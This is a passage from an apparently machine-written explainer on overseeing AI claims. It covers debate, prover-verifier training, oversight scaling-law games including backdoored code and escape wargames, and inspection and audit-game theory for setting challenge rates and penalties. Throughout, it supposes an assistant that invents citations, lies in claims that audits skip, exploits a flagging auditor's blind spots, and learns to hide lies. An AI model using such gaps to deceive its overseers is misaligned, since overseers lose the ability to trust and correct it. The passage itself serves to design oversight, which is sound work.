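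Alternatively, the submitter can attach a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, which anyone can check quickly. Conway and colleagues, who work for the company that built opML, estimate that producing such a proof adds more than 1,000 times the memory and computation of the original. They cite a model with only a million parameters for which this took about 80 minutes. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier and come from advocates of the competing method.

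Both methods establish only that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. If the research assistant invents a citation, a perfect record of its computation will confirm that the model produced the citation, but not that the cited source exists. Halving suits claims such as "this program returned this total", but it helps little in disputes over whether a summary is fair.

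### Debate and prover-verifier training

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two AI systems, which extends the idea of narrowing to arguments. Each debater points out the weakest part of the other's case, so the judge has to follow only one line of argument. In theory, with perfect play, this lets a judge settle far harder questions than they could by reading a single written argument.

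Experiments with language models came later and gave mixed support. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested judges who answered questions about a story they could not read. Debate between models that had read it raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks. They also found that it helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the debaters had the same information as the judge and were only more capable. The second situation is closer to overseeing an AI that reasons better than its overseer.

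Prover-verifier training aims to make the original answer easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model, the verifier, could follow. In some rounds they rewarded the solver for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, then trained the verifier to catch them. People working under a time limit became better at judging the solutions the solver wrote when it was rewarded for being correct and convincing the verifier. Training for correct answers alone made solutions harder to check. The time limit makes this a fairly direct test of lowering c, although school mathematics is an easy setting because every problem has a known answer.

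The main objection to debate concerns arguments whose flaw nobody can find, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater presents a long argument in which some step is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step fails, and the judge cannot distinguish this from a sound argument. Halving fails here because neither side knows whether the first half of the argument is sound, whereas in a computation the challenger can work out the correct state at every midpoint.

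In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover can dispute these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on a disputed claim. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one.

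The most important of these assumptions is stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities must not change the answer. Long chains of reasoning can easily violate it. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 independent steps to be right. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being right, but at 99.99% per step it has a 90% chance. No estimator is likely to be precise enough to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%. The remedy therefore seems more promising for claims with several separate lines of support, and it remains a theoretical result.

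### When the AI is more capable than the overseer

A check also loses value if the AI is good enough to defeat it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games in which one language model acted as overseer and another tried to get past it. They scored the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven. If skill at oversight simply followed general ability and neither role had an advantage, the overseer would succeed 50% of the time against an equally able opponent, 24% when 200 points behind, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

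The real games departed from this pattern. Engels and colleagues used the measured scores to estimate the success of nested oversight. In this method, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
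| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Success falls further when the system under oversight is stronger. Debate did best because, at least on the main set of questions, more capable judges scored higher while more capable debaters did not. On another set, more capable judges scored hardly any higher either. The experiment also assumed that the two debaters oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Such results are also hard to interpret. In the code game, for example, stronger models won more often mainly because more of the faults they planted worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

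The models in these games are now old, and the percentages depend on lines fitted to their scores, so the ranking of the games is more informative than the exact figures. For the research office, a growing gap in ability would mostly reduce the detection probability d. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the predicted deception rate would rise from 10% to 80%. Cheaper checks could not fully make up for that, because returning the rate to 10% would require the challenge cost and the false-accusation penalty to fall from a combined $20 to $2.50, and the penalty alone is $10.

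### When cheaper checks lead to less disclosure

So far, the AI's claim and the evidence for it have stayed the same while checking became cheaper. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) lets the evidence change. In its model, a sender wants people to accept something that is either good or bad, as when a company wants people to buy its product. The sender first chooses how informative a public test to run, with more informative tests costing it more. It cannot alter or hide the result, so it can withhold information by choosing a weak test but cannot lie. Each receiver sees the result, may pay to learn the truth, and then accepts or rejects.

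Checking hurts the sender when a receiver who was about to accept discovers that the product is bad, and helps when a receiver who was about to reject discovers that it is good. When public tests are cheap for the sender, the harm outweighs the benefit. The sender then responds to cheaper checks by making its test at least as informative as before, so that a favourable result survives more scrutiny, and receivers gain. When public tests are expensive, the benefit can outweigh the harm, and the sender spends less on the test and leaves receivers to check for themselves.

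Receivers can end up worse off as a result. The table shows one case, calculated with Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas. One product in ten is good, a receiver accepts a product if it is at least as likely to be good as bad, and a wrong decision costs the receiver 1. The cost of a check varies between receivers, and the average falls by half.

| | Dearer checks | Cheaper checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a check | 0.50 | 0.25 |
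| What the sender's test does | Passes every good product and one bad one in nine | The sender runs no test |
| Receivers who check | 10% | 20% |
| Receivers who end up certain of the truth | 90% | 20% |
| Receiver's average loss, including checks | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| Sender's average payoff | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Twice as many receivers check, but far fewer learn the truth, because the sender no longer runs the public test that had ruled out most bad products for everyone. The sender is worse off too, but with checks now cheap, it would be even worse off if it paid for the test. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this can happen for any initial probability of a good product below one half, though only for some combinations of costs. The result depends on disclosure being costly to the sender. In an earlier model by Matysková and Montes, where disclosure is free, cheaper checking does not harm receivers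 who face this kind of yes-or-no choice.

An AI assistant could be in a similar position if its training rewards accepted claims and penalises long answers. Suppose the research office buys a tool that finds any source in seconds. The assistant might then stop giving page numbers because the overseer can manage without them, and some of the time saved would be lost. No experiment has yet shown a trained model doing this for that reason. The risk is still a good reason to accept claims only when they come with the required evidence, so that the assistant cannot provide less of it when checking becomes easier.

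Sharing verdicts also reduces the effort of checking, since one check can serve many people. In the same model, receivers check less when they expect to hear of other people's findings, but they are better off on average for any given public test result. Within one range of checking costs, wider sharing also leads the sender to disclose more, whereas lowering the cost of each check leads it to disclose less.

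## Fixing a challenge rate in advance and spreading it over claims

Checks that take fewer resources lower the break-even deception rate, but the AI still gains from some lying as long as the overseer decides claim by claim whether a check is worthwhile. An overseer who sets the challenge rate in advance, announces it and keeps to it can eliminate that gain with only slightly more checking.

### What commitment saves

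In the starting case of the inspection game, a check costs 1, catching a lie is worth 20 and a false accusation costs nothing. The AI gains 1 from an accepted lie and loses 9 from an exposed one. Suppose the value of catching a lie comes entirely from avoiding harm, so each accepted lie costs the overseer 20. If the overseer doesn't commit to a challenge rate in advance, the AI lies in 5% of claims and the overseer challenges 10%. Per claim, the overseer spends 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on checks and loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 to accepted lies, a total of 1. Checking every claim would cost the same, because the overseer is indifferent between accepting and challenging at this equilibrium.

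If the overseer instead commits to challenging 10.1% of claims, a lie brings the AI 0.899 × 1 − 0.101 × 9 = −0.01 on average, against 0 for honesty, so the AI does better never to lie. The overseer's only cost is then the checks, at about 0.1 per claim. Its total cost falls by nine tenths, although it checks almost the same share of claims as before.

The saving in the research office is similar. If the office doesn't commit to a challenge rate, the week's 125 challenges cost $1,250, the 115 that fail cost another $1,150 in penalties, and the 90 undetected lies cost $21,600, for a total of $24,000. If it commits to a rate of 12.6%, it pays for 126 failed challenges at $20 each, or $2,520. Honest mistakes would add to both totals.

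If the overseer commits to a challenge rate in advance, raising the lie penalty from 9 to 19 halves the total cost, because the overseer can halve the challenge rate and still deter every lie. Without commitment, the same increase leaves the total cost at 1, because the extra undetected lies cancel the saving on checks.

The rate has to be slightly above the break-even point, because at that point an AI has no reason to prefer honesty to lying. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Someone entitled to 1 who claims 2 loses 4 if audited, so lying breaks even at an audit rate of 25%. The auditor's guaranteed payoff is only 0.25 at exactly that rate, but almost 1.875 just above it. No rate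 is best in this example, because any rate above 25% costs more than one slightly closer to 25%.

A real overseer needs a much wider margin, because the detection probability d is a guess. If d is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the overseer in the research office must challenge 16.7% of claims to deter lying. At 12.6%, the assistant would gain by lying in every claim, and an overseer who stuck to the rule would let through more than 900 false claims a week. Committing to a rate that is too low can be far worse than not committing at all. A rate of 20% would cost $4,000 a week and would deter lying for any d above 0.5. It also seems wise to commit to a minimum rate that the overseer is free to exceed.

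### The theory of costly verification

Since the 1970s, economists have studied checking policies that are fixed in advance, under the name "costly state verification". *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) groups this work with research on inspection games and tax compliance, which also studies how to deter people from misrepresenting what only they know.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a borrower who privately sees how much a project earned and a lender who must pay to find out. If the repayment depended on the borrower's unchecked word, the borrower would always report the figure with the smallest payment. The repayment therefore has to be the same for every report the lender leaves unchecked, and the lender has to check any report that would reduce it. This is much like ordinary debt, with a fixed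 sum due and an investigation if the borrower cannot pay.

An overseer can use the same reasoning to decide which claims not to check. For example, an assistant's admission that a statement has no source doesn't need a check if the assistant gains nothing by making it, but does if the admission lets the assistant skip an hour of searching, because then it may be false.

Townsend's main contract requires checking some reports every time. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, explained why random checks usually do better. If a liar who is sure to be caught ends up strictly worse off than an honest person, the checker can skip some checks and still deter lying. They also found that a person whose report survives an audit should receive a reward. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, reached similar conclusions about a collector who does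 not know how much wealth people have. The collector audits at random, audits people less often the more wealth they report, and gives a rebate to those whose reports prove honest.

A bonus for claims that survive a challenge deters lying because all honest claims, and no lies, survive a perfect check. In the starting case, a bonus of 10 reward points for each surviving claim would lower the required challenge rate from 10% to 5%. Without a challenge rate fixed in advance, the bonus would backfire if the points came from the overseer. With imperfect checks, it would help less because some lies would also receive it.

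Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied a setting without fines or bonuses. Several candidates want something that only one can have, and each privately knows how much the person handing it out would gain by choosing them. Under the best rule, that person picks a favourite and a threshold. Suppose a research office will use one of three AI systems' drafts, a check costs $10, system A is the favourite and the threshold is $50. If B and C say their drafts are worth $55 and $40, both values are below the threshold after subtracting the cost of a check, so the office uses A's draft unchecked. If B instead says $85, the office checks the draft with the highest stated value after subtracting that cost, and uses it if the statement is true. The office never makes more than one check, and a system gains nothing by exaggerating, because any exaggeration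 that would win would be checked.

### Keeping to the rule when checks find nothing

All these results assume that the checker will do as promised. Once the assistant in the research office stops lying, every challenge costs $20 and finds at most an honest mistake. The office would save $2,520 in any single week by skipping the checks, but if it did, the assistant would again have an incentive to lie.

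*Auditing without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) derives the best contract for a buyer who cannot promise to audit a supplier's costs. Under this contract, the supplier lies some of the time, because complete honesty would leave the buyer with no reason to audit. The lack of commitment also leads the buyer to order an inefficient quantity, so the harm extends beyond auditing.

One remedy is to give the checks to someone who has no reason to stop doing them. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) showed in *Delegation as Commitment* that a government unable to commit to a tax-audit policy can get much the same benefit by delegating audits to an agency with suitable incentives. The research office could pay a reviewer $10 for each assigned check, whatever the verdict. If it paid only for catches, the reviewer would earn nothing once the lies stopped and would again have a reason to stop checking. A reviewer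 paid the same for every check may rush, though, and the office might have to plant known errors to find out.

If the office instead sets a budget in advance that it can spend only on checks, skipping a check saves nothing. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) includes such a budget in a design for long-lived personal AI agents. In each cycle, software chooses the combination of checking methods most likely to expose a false claim within the budget. Suppose the budget is $20, a search for the quotation costs $5 and exposes half of all lies, and a second reader costs $15 and exposes 80%. Using both exposes 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%, if they miss lies independently. That assumption is optimistic, because a real quotation used misleadingly could get past both.

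The same software assigns audits at random, on the grounds that predictable audits are no better than none against an agent that games them. An overseer who checks every eighth claim audits 12.5% of claims, but an assistant that learns the pattern can lie in the other seven without being audited. The random draw should come after the assistant submits the claim, and the overseer should not be able to overrule the result.

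For a trained model, the relevant rate is the share of training episodes that included a challenge. If the office announces a rate of 12.6% but only 5% of training episodes include a challenge, the model is trained at the 5% rate. A model may also act on the rule if its instructions describe it, but an overseer cannot assume that the instructions will affect its behavior more than thousands of rewards did.

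### Claims that differ in what a lie gains

So far every lie has brought the assistant the same gain. Suppose instead that the 1,000 weekly claims are background facts, citations and headline results, and that readers reward an impressive headline result far more than a background fact. The average gain from a lie is still 1 point, the lie penalty F is 9 and d is 0.8. For each kind of claim, a lie breaks even when the challenge rate is g/(d(g + F)), where g is the gain from a lie of that kind.

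| Kind of claim | Claims per week | Gain from an accepted lie | Challenge rate needed | Checks per week, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 600 | 0.5 | 6.6% | 40 |
| Citations | 300 | 1 | 12.5% | 38 |
| Headline results | 100 | 4 | 38.5% | 39 |

The overseer can deter all lying with about 117 checks if it varies the challenge rate across claims. A single rate would have to be 38.5%, which would take 385 checks, and only 240 are available. Spreading those 240 evenly gives a rate of 24%, at which lying about headline results would still gain the assistant 1.5 points on average.

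If illness cuts the overseer's time to 80 checks a week, the best split depends on how the assistant chooses its lies. Das and colleagues give a formula that leaves every kind of lie with the same profit, u. Adapted to imperfect checks, it sets the check rate for each kind at (g − u)/(d(g + F)). With 80 checks, u is about 0.28 points, and no other split can bring the profit from the most tempting lie below that. This is a good plan against someone who will commit a single violation and looks for the most profitable one.

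Under that plan, an assistant that treats each claim separately would gain 0.28 points by lying in any of its 1,000 claims, so it would have reason to lie in all of them. Spreading too few checks evenly over temptations can therefore fail to deter any lies. Against such an assistant, the overseer should use 77 checks to fully deter lies about citations and headline results, and accept that the 600 background facts are almost unprotected.

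### Audit games

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, developed a general method for such choices. Their example is a hospital whose employees may look at patients' records without permission. It models the process as follows:

1. The hospital lists the targets, such as individual accesses to records. Each target has its own value to a violator and its own harm to the hospital.
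2. It chooses a probability of auditing each target. In the basic model it can audit only one, so the probabilities add up to 1.
3. It chooses a punishment level x between 0 and 1, which applies when an audit finds a violation. A higher level costs the hospital more whether or not anyone breaks the rules, because harsh punishment makes for a fearful workplace.
4. An employee who knows the probabilities and the punishment picks the target with the highest expected payoff.

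The hospital finds the best policy by treating each record in turn as the employee's best target. For each one, it looks for the probabilities and punishment level that serve the hospital best while keeping that record at least as tempting as every other. It then chooses the best of these solutions. A dummy target with no gain and no punishment can represent obeying the rules. The hospital may deliberately leave one record tempting because a violation there does less harm than elsewhere.

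For any fixed punishment level x, each of these problems is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Letting x vary makes the problem much harder, because the expected punishment is the audit probability multiplied by x. The hospital's payoff can rise and fall several times as x increases, so a search that keeps halving the range may find a peak that isn't the highest. Blocki and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that, apart from two special cases, every other target at the best solution is either exactly as tempting as the chosen one or receives no audits. Sorting the targets by their value to the violator leaves a modest number of cases, each of which can be solved by finding the roots of a polynomial in one variable.

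They argue that commitment suits settings where the other side can observe the policy or the auditor publishes it, and that it gives the auditor a better payoff than any equilibrium without commitment. Such a policy also doesn't depend on secrecy, which is useful against an AI that may infer the rule from experience.

In most organisations several people do the checking, and not all of them can check everything. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to cover this. Each auditor can examine one target at a time from a permitted list. If only two auditors are qualified to examine certain targets, the audit probabilities for those targets cannot add up to more than 2. The paper proves that any probabilities that meet all such limits can be turned into an actual schedule. Stating the problem this way, with the punishment level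 tried in small steps, made the computation up to three times as fast in tests.

Such limits can leave an overseer unable to deter lying even with plenty of time overall. Suppose only one specialist can judge the headline results and has time for 30 a week. A 30% challenge rate is below the 38.5% needed, so the assistant gains 0.88 points on average by lying about headline results, no matter how many citations other people check. In the extended model, the penalty can also differ by target. Raising the lie penalty from 9 to 13 for headline results alone would lower the required rate to 29.4%, which the specialist could just manage.

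### Fixed rules against adaptive ones

An overseer could also let the rates depend on the claims it receives, for instance by checking more headline results in a week with unusually many. Das and colleagues studied whether this helps. In their model, a large population reports private facts to an agency, as when applicants for a US benefit with a $2,000 asset limit report their assets. A fixed policy sets an audit probability for each possible report in advance, while an adaptive policy sets the probabilities after seeing how many people made each report.

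Das and colleagues prove that an adaptive rule gains the agency nothing over well-chosen fixed rates when each audit has a cost and there is no cap on the number of audits. This holds even if the agency threatens to audit everyone when the reports look wrong. The proof assumes that penalties grow no faster, in proportion, than the payments people can claim, and that no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports.

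That assumption fits a benefits office better than an AI assistant. One model produces all 1,000 claims in the research office, so a change in its behaviour changes the whole pattern. A rule that raises next week's challenge rate after a bad week might deter the model in a way the theorem doesn't cover. The result is more encouraging for an overseer of many separate models, because a short table of fixed rates would work as well as an elaborate rule.

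A cap on the number of audits creates a different danger. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the top benefit is $300, the next is $200, and the penalty for a false claim to the top one is $1,000. If 200 people truly qualify for the top benefit and everyone is honest, 100 audits cover half of the top claims, and a lie would lose about $200 on average. If all 1,000 claim the top benefit, the same 100 audits cover only 10% of them. Someone entitled to $200 then expects 300 − 0.1 × 1,000 = $200 from lying, the same as from honesty, and everyone entitled to less prefers to lie. Honesty and widespread lying can each persist under the same budget, because each additional liar lowers the chance that the others are audited.

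An overseer of AI should therefore commit to a rate of checking instead of a number of checks. If an assistant doubled its output to 2,000 claims, a fixed quota of 126 checks would cover only 6.3% of them. With 240 checks available each week, the office can sustain a rate of 12.5% for at most 1,920 claims. Beyond that, it has to refuse claims or leave some kinds of false claims undeterred.

Das and colleagues also consider an agency that doesn't know how many people of each type to expect. It can try a small set of candidate policies, and over many rounds its average result approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

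### Experiments on splitting a limited budget

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) offers some evidence from trained agents that the way an audit budget is split matters. It starts with agents in 24 networks that have learned to keep silent about unsafe tasks, and retrains them under different allocations of equal audit budgets. The reference allocation met the paper's mathematical condition for deterrence on every network, and uniform audits met it on none. Among allocations that tied on a simpler measure, the one selected with the help of this condition reduced the unsafe work that agents completed, but one that only evened out the audit rates did not. The allocations differed in several ways, so the condition may not have caused the reduction.

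The order in which a single busy auditor takes cases can matter as much as the challenge rates. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated language models allocating resources while another model audited their decisions. As the workload rose, the auditor reached fewer cases but judged those it reached about as well as before. With the same capacity and the same cases, coverage was 65.6% when the auditor worked in order of arrival and 91.7% when it took the riskiest cases first. If cases drop out of the queue without any notice, the system can look from outside as if it had nothing to report.

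Those models were not trying to evade the audit. A strategic assistant could learn which kinds of claims are ranked as low risk and lie in those. An overseer who ranks claims by risk should therefore still check enough claims at random to deter lies in the low-ranked ones.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) studies when a person should step in to correct an AI that works through a long task in stages. If checks take almost no time, the best schedule spaces them nearly evenly, so three checks in a twelve-stage task might come after stages 3, 6 and 9. Longer drafts usually take more time to review, so the checks should come earlier, with each gap at least as long as the one before it. If review time grows fast enough as the draft gets longer, the three checks should come after stages 1, 2 and 3. This makes sense for an honest AI whose early mistakes spoil later work. But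 an AI that gains from lying would learn that nobody checks its work beyond stage 3, so the overseer would need to add a random check later in the task.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested audit budgets more directly. One copy of the language model GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed a deal, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected it. The trader could attach four claims in a fixed format, covering the purpose of the deal, two risk limits and its own confidence. The manager audited a set share of proposals and checked one, two or all four of the claims. Each setting ran for 1,000 episodes.

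The clearest benefit came from having claims to check. Among borderline deals that complied with the limits, the manager approved at most about 9% when the trader gave no claims and more than 96% when it did. Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that random spot-checks deterred deception, because few of the approved deals broke the rules under any audit budget, but their own condition for deterrence makes this doubtful. Ignoring the effort of writing an explanation, misreporting stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection reaches V/(V + L), where V is the gain from an approved bad deal and L is the loss from detection. V and L are the same quantities as g and F. In the test of incentives, the manager audited 30% of proposals, so the probability of detection could not exceed 30%.

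| Incentives | Gain V | Loss L | Detection needed to deter | Share of approved deals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Heavy punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Audits were frequent enough to deter a calculating trader only when punishment was heavy, yet bad approvals were rare throughout. The rate of bad approvals also stayed below 1% in the main experiment when the manager made no audits. Most likely, the trader rarely tried to pass off a bad deal, or the manager's other rules stopped it.

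The results for smaller budgets are also odd. Audits of all four claims failed in 26% of cases, but audits of one random claim never failed. If the traders had behaved the same way under both, a single check should have found a problem at least a quarter as often as a full audit, or in about 6.5% of cases. Either the traders reported differently or the single check could not detect most inconsistencies. The experiment therefore supports asking for claims in a checkable form, but it provides little evidence about how few checks are enough.

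### When the AI chooses what to have checked

An AI often knows better than its overseer which of its claims are shaky. *The Oversight Game* lets it use that knowledge. At each step, the AI either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The human can correct the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

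Under the main theorem, if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing, the human cannot lose. This holds when the game has a potential function, a single score that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. A switch that benefits the AI must then raise the score, and with it the human's payoff, unless the human gains something simply from being asked. Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to meet the conditions, and the result is then true almost by definition.

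The experiments use a shared reward of this kind. In a small grid world, an unsafe action reduces the reward by 50 points, while asking and overseeing reduce it by 0.1 each, so asking is worthwhile whenever it removes a risk of more than about 0.4%. The two players intervened in about half of all steps at first and in 28% by the end, when no safety violations remained. In a more realistic test, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned the roles of AI and human on simulated tasks such as sharing access to a smart lock. At risky points, the AI asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

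These figures show that models can learn to request checks where they are useful, at least when a model also plays the human, but not that a model with something to hide would ask. An assistant that gains from an invented citation would play instead of asking, and in this game nobody could then stop it. *The Oversight Game* includes a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards differ slightly, but it offers much less protection in long tasks. If each reward can differ from the shared one by 0.1 points per step and the players discount the future by 1% per step, the human could lose up to 40 points, almost as much as from an unsafe action.

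*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the idea to players who each know something the other doesn't. The AI sees the human's choice to trust or oversee only when it asks, so an AI that always plays learns nothing from that choice about what the human wants. This gives a cooperative AI a reason to ask besides avoiding mistakes.

The research office could combine random challenges with checks that the assistant requests. A rate of 12.6% takes 126 checks a week, which leaves 114 for claims that the assistant flags as uncertain. Flagging a claim should exempt the assistant from the lie penalty but slightly reduce its reward, so that it doesn't flag everything. The office has to challenge unflagged claims at the full 12.6% rate, because the assistant could still gain by lying in them.

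## Setting the penalty for a lie that is caught

Challenging an AI's claims deters lying only if a caught lie is penalized. An overseer who has committed to a challenge rate can lower it without weakening deterrence by raising the lie penalty F. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give the standard example in *Public Enforcement of Law*. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection costs an offender $1,000 on average, and so does a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. The second policy deters equally well with far fewer inspections. Following Becker, they conclude that in the simplest case the fine should be as large as the offender can pay.

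The main reason not to combine an enormous penalty with hardly any checks is that verdicts are sometimes wrong. That combination otherwise seems to follow from this argument, because an AI has no bank balance to limit F.

### When verdicts condemn true claims

Let t be the chance that a verdict condemns a challenged lie, which is the detection probability d of earlier sections. Let e be the chance that a verdict condemns a challenged claim that is true. If the overseer challenges a share q of claims, a lie brings the AI g − qt(g + F) on average. A true claim now has an expected cost as well, qeF. Lying and honesty break even when g − qt(g + F) = −qeF, which gives

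q = g/(t(g + F) − eF).

With t = 0.8, e = 0.1, g = 1 and F = 9, the required rate is 14.1%. It would be 10% with perfect verdicts, and 12.5% if verdicts missed some lies but never condemned a true claim. Polinsky and Shavell explain why both kinds of error weaken deterrence. Missing lies lowers the expected penalty for lying, and condemning true claims raises the expected penalty for honesty, so each narrows the gap between the two. The research office's rate of 12.6% is slightly too low if one in ten challenges to true claims ends in a wrongful condemnation.

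The table shows what happens to an assistant that makes 1,000 true claims a week as the penalty rises and the office lowers the challenge rate to match.

| Lie penalty F | Challenge rate needed | Checks per week | True claims condemned per week | Average loss per true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.5% | 345 | 34.5 | 0.103 |
| 9 | 14.1% | 141 | 14.1 | 0.127 |
| 19 | 7.1% | 71 | 7.1 | 0.135 |
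| 99 | 1.4% | 14 | 1.4 | 0.141 |

Raising the penalty F from 9 to 99 saves 127 checks a week, but it does not reduce the average loss on honest claims. A tenth as many are wrongly judged to be lies, but each of those loses eleven times as much. As F grows, the average loss approaches g·e/(t − e), or about 0.14 points. Only more accurate verdicts or a smaller gain from lying can lower this limit.

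Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar challenge rate in an appendix on fallible verdicts. In this section's symbols it is g/((t − e)F), or 15.9% for the research office. It is higher because, as before, their model lets the solver keep the gain from a condemned lie. Under that assumption, the average loss on a true claim at this rate is g·e/(t − e) whatever the penalty, and no challenge rate deters lying unless F exceeds g/(t − e), about 1.4 points here. Their formula also allows for a solver that sometimes makes a false claim when it intends a true one, and a true claim when it intends a lie. If that happens 4% of the time, the required rate rises to 17.3%.

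The same appendix describes a danger in paying challengers by the verdict. Suppose the office gives a reviewer $240 for each challenged claim that is ruled false, and the reviewer pays $10 for each check and loses another $10 if the claim is ruled true. Challenging a certainly true claim then earns the reviewer 0.1 × 240 − 0.9 × 10 − 10 = $5 on average. The reviewer would challenge every claim, and the assistant would lose an average of 0.9 points per true claim instead of 0.127.

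### Claims the AI stops making

An assistant can also avoid the penalty by saying nothing. It does better to stay silent unless a true claim would earn at least about 0.13 points more than silence. Polinsky and Shavell note the same effect in law, where the risk of wrongful liability discourages people from useful activities such as driving. In the research office, the assistant would first stop stating minor background facts, which earn little.

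The assistant would also have less reason to make surprising claims, because a checker is more likely to reject them. If the chance of a wrongful verdict on an obscure source is 0.3, the assistant loses 0.38 points on average by citing it. The overseer would then receive fewer of the claims it would have had the most trouble finding itself, and the record of verdicts would not show that they were missing.

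Some abstention is useful, though. Suppose a claim earns half a point unless it is judged false. At a challenge rate of 14.1% and a penalty of 9, the assistant gains on average from making the claim only if it is at least 61% sure the claim is true. The penalty therefore discourages guessing, and the solver trained by Agarwal and colleagues did abstain mostly on tasks it would have got wrong. But an overseer cannot adjust this effect separately from the loss of true claims, because the same expected penalty causes both.

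Abstention also makes lies easier to deter when the assistant has no source. If it can safely admit this, it can be honest without risking a wrongful verdict, and the required challenge rate goes back to 12.5%.

### Making the penalty fall on the right claims

The office can protect honest claims by checking a claim again before penalising it. If the two checks err independently, both will reject a true claim 1% of the time and a lie 64% of the time. The required challenge rate rises only from 14.1% to 15.8%, while the average loss on a true claim falls from 0.127 to 0.014 points. The office would make about 158 first checks and 16 second checks a week, well within its limit of 240. The benefit shrinks if both checkers misunderstand a claim in the same way, so the second should ideally use a different method.

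Agarwal and colleagues propose a more selective approach, in which an auditor flags suspicious claims and a judge reviews every flagged claim plus a random share of the rest. Suppose the auditor flags 20% of lies and 2% of true claims, and the judge reviews 2% of unflagged claims. With the same t and e, this deters lying with about 40 reviews a week, and a true claim loses only 0.036 points on average.

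The saving depends on how well both the judge and the auditor perform. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the judge's accuracy on flagged answers may differ from its overall accuracy. It may well be worse, since a true claim that gets flagged probably looks false. An assistant might also learn which lies the auditor never flags. The judge would review those lies only 2% of the time, and the assistant would gain 0.84 points from each on average. Unless the overseer is confident that the auditor has no such blind spots, random reviews have to provide most of the deterrence.

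### What it costs to punish

Imposing a penalty may cost the overseer money. Polinsky and Shavell add this cost to the fine. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected, and the fine costs $500 to collect, the fine should be $4,500 instead of $4,000. Their formula assumes that some offences are worth allowing if the offender pays the fine, which is rarely true of lies. But collection costs are still a reason to make penalties heavy and rare. If the office spends $30 reviewing each condemnation, an honest assistant causes about $420 of review work a week at a penalty of 9 and about $40 at a penalty of 99.

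Severe penalties have other drawbacks. They can lead an AI to make fewer useful claims, which is the closest equivalent to the fearful workplace that Blocki and colleagues describe. A penalty also rewards anything that keeps a lie from being discovered, so it can teach a model to hide its lies instead of to stop lying.

Very rare penalties also train a model unreliably. Suppose the assistant lies in 50 of its 1,000 weekly claims. At a penalty of 9 and the matching challenge rate, challenges would catch five or six of those lies a week. At a penalty of 99 and its matching rate, they would catch none in more than half of all weeks, and in those weeks training would only reward lying. Some training methods also clip or rescale rewards, so a penalty of 99 might have little more effect than a penalty of 9.

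Uniformly severe penalties have another drawback, which Polinsky and Shavell discuss as marginal deterrence. A kidnapper has no reason to spare the victim if killing them would not lengthen the sentence. Likewise, if an invented page number carries the same penalty as an invented headline result, an assistant that is going to lie has no reason to keep the lie small. Penalties should therefore rise with the harm a lie does, but the overseer must then check more often for small lies, because their penalties are lighter.

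For the research office, these considerations favour a moderate penalty. With F = 9, the required rate stays within the 24% that the office has time for, even if t is only 0.6. A heavier penalty would save time, but the office would do better to spend its spare time on second checks.

### False statements and misleading ones

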